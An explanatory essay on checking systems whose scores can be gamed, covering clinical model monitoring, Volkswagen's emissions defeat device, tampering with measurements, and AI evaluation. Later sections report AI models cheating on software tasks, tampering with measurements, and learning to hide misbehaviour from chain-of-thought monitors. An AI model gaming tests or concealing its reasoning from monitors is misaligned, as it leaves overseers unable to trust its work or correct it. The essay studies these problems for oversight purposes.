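The 2022 paper also tests the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, with a model that predicts nausea after an operation. The alarm went off in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. But the researchers used past records, so the model's predictions had not influenced anyone's treatment. The test shows that the method can detect a real change, but not how well it works when the model's predictions affect treatment.

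### Withholding some alerts

A more direct remedy is a *randomised holdout*, in which the hospital withholds the alert for some patients chosen at random. If it did this for 10 of the 100 flagged patients, and doctors treated none of them early, about 6 would go into shock. The hospital could then see that about 60 per cent of the model's flags were correct.

The ethical objection is that withholding alerts may harm patients. Estimating the 60 per cent to within 10 points requires withholding alerts for about 92 flagged patients. About 55 of them would go into shock, compared with 14 if doctors had treated them, which is about 41 extra cases. Feng and colleagues mention withholding recommendations at random only "when it is deemed ethical". Withholding alerts is easier to justify before anyone knows whether they help. A hospital can also run a model without showing its scores to doctors,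 as Dutta and colleagues did in Massachusetts, but the model will start to affect outcomes once the alerts are switched on. Withholding alerts only for borderline scores would do less harm, but would provide no evidence about the patients at highest risk.

Causal estimates are meant to get the same information from ordinary records. They give more weight to untreated patients of a type doctors usually treat, much as active testing gives more weight to claims it rarely selects. In the table, doctors treated everyone the model flagged, so there are no untreated patients among them to weight. Feng and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that a more accurate model makes this problem more likely.

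A model that predicts the risk both with and without treatment is easier to check. For the 100 flagged patients, the correct average risk with treatment is 15 per cent, and the hospital can compare the model's prediction of that risk directly with what happened. This does not test the prediction of 60 per cent without treatment, but a fault in the input data would often affect both predictions.

The 2023 paper simulates a model of this kind, which predicts, with and without a follow-up appointment, whether patients will need to return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers tried three criteria for raising an alarm, each on both ordinary and randomised data. The best criterion was whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, and it worked about equally well on both kinds of data. For the other two, randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients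 with appointments but slowed it when the change affected those without. A procedure that ignored feedback was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. It was fast partly because it reacted to the effect of introducing the model.

These results weaken the case for withholding care merely to monitor a model. But they depend on the records containing everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which a hospital cannot verify from those same records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists another method, intended to determine whether the model or something else caused a change in the data.

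### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars met US limits on nitrogen oxides in the official laboratory test and exceeded them on the road. A study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, revealed the difference. European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted four to seven times the permitted amount on average, so the ICCT paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three diesel cars in the United States.

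Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted the cars with portable instruments that measured the exhaust as they were driven. Their five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car about 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. The report did not name the models, but slides by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, identify them.

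| Car | Official laboratory cycle, grams per km | On the five routes, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road |

The limit was 0.07 grams per mile (about 0.043 per kilometre), so both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had in the laboratory.

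The study ruled out several innocent explanations. The researchers had scanned each car's computer for fault codes, finding none, and had compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's. Diesel engines emit more when cold, and only the official test included a cold start, so the comparison should have favoured the road results. The BMW showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

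Even so, the high readings did not prove deliberate cheating. The Passat averaged six times the limit on the long trip but met it on flat stretches under cruise control, so hills and traffic affected its emissions. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

The ICCT passed the results to the regulators and alerted Volkswagen. After regulators demanded an explanation, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained illegal software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The software recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The first notice covered about 482,000 cars sold since 2008, so the detection delay was about seven years. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a later total of about 590,000 vehicles,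 some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit. The ICCT estimates that the affair cost Volkswagen more than $34 billion.

Repeating the official test in other laboratories would not have exposed the software, which would have detected the test there too. A week after the first notice, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would screen for such devices as part of its compliance programme.

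### The diamond and the camera

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI system can acquire a similar fault without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and reward the system when the picture shows the diamond in its place. The system can earn the reward by protecting the diamond or by making the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. Both produce the same picture, so people reward both equally.

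The system has to predict the effects of its actions, so its internal calculations may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore ask how to train a second component, a "reporter", to use this information to answer questions truthfully. People can train it on cases where they know the answer. But a reporter can give the right answer in all those cases either by translating what the system has calculated about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. These two methods give different answers only when the camera misleads people, and people cannot label those cases correctly. The paper considers several ways to favour the truthful reporter and finds a possible counterexample to each.

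*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger and colleagues, 2023) presents a test based on a simpler version of the problem. Each of its four text-based datasets contains cases with several measurements of whether something happened. Sometimes all the measurements are positive because it did happen, and sometimes because of tampering. A detection method has to tell these apart, although it has reliable labels only for cases without tampering. On most of the datasets, the best methods beat simple baselines but still made errors. The paper called for better benchmarks and for experiments that train a system to act, since its cases were artificial.

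Later work looked for the missing information inside models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple programs that read the models' internal values could usually recover the correct answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the correct answers and had created the fault themselves, so the result does not show that the method would work on a fault that arose in ordinary training.

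### One model, three scores

By 2026, cheating was common enough to make a leading model's ability hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the detected cases.

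| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on properly. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success. Excluding the attempts where METR detected cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR based its judgment that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

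METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. It warned that much less visible misbehaviour in a later model could be a bad sign. Suppose 20 of 100 runs involve cheating and a monitor catches 18. If it catches only 2 with the next model, cheating may have become rare, or the monitor may now be missing most of it. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

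METR's own access came with conditions. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor can search it for signs of cheating that the final answer does not show. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that this worked much better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. But when they penalised a model in training for reasoning that revealed cheating, the model kept cheating and eventually stopped revealing it in its reasoning. METR therefore counts OpenAI's practice of not training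 against the chain of thought as a good sign.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and in some tests the monitors missed its misbehaviour. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show what it can do when instructed, not how often it evades monitors in normal use. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

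OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depended partly on its written reasoning, less revealing reasoning could have reduced their number without any change in behaviour. Evidence from outside the chain of thought, such as a record of which files the model changed, would help to show whether its behaviour had improved. OpenAI says the results underline the need for other ways to audit its models.

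### Evidence the system cannot influence

An independent check needs evidence that the system cannot affect. A log that a program can edit does not qualify, nor does a patient's outcome if the program's alert has changed the treatment. A person could enter the vault and test the diamond without using the camera.

The system also should not be able to predict when or how the check will happen. Volkswagen's software could recognise the official test because the test always followed the same pattern. Checking randomly selected cases prevents this even when the method is public, unless the system can recognise those cases before it acts.

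Developers should not train the system on the results of a check. Keeping the results out of the reward is not enough, because developers can also select for a model that passes. Suppose every version of a model cheats, and a check misses the cheating in one version out of ten. If the developers keep making new versions until one passes, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding one within 20 attempts, and it will still cheat. Developers therefore have to keep some checks out of both training and the choice between versions, even though the results could have helped them improve the model.

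### Tasks that people cannot judge

One objection is that independent evidence may not exist for the tasks where people would most need it. People can open a vault or drive a car with instruments attached, but they may have no equivalent check for an AI system's plan to reorganise a power grid over 20 years, or for a program too long for anyone to understand. A second AI model could review the work, but leading models share many errors, and the second model's training may have rewarded convincing answers too.

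This is less of a problem where checking is much easier than doing the work. A small, well-tested program can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, however the proof was produced. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. For other tasks, the evidence arrives late. People will eventually find out whether a plan for a power grid was good, but by then the damage may be hard to undo.

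Researchers have also tried to help people judge answers they could not assess alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. The researchers could calculate these percentages because they knew the answers. For a question that nobody can answer independently, an operator would have to assume that debate works as well as it did in the experiment.
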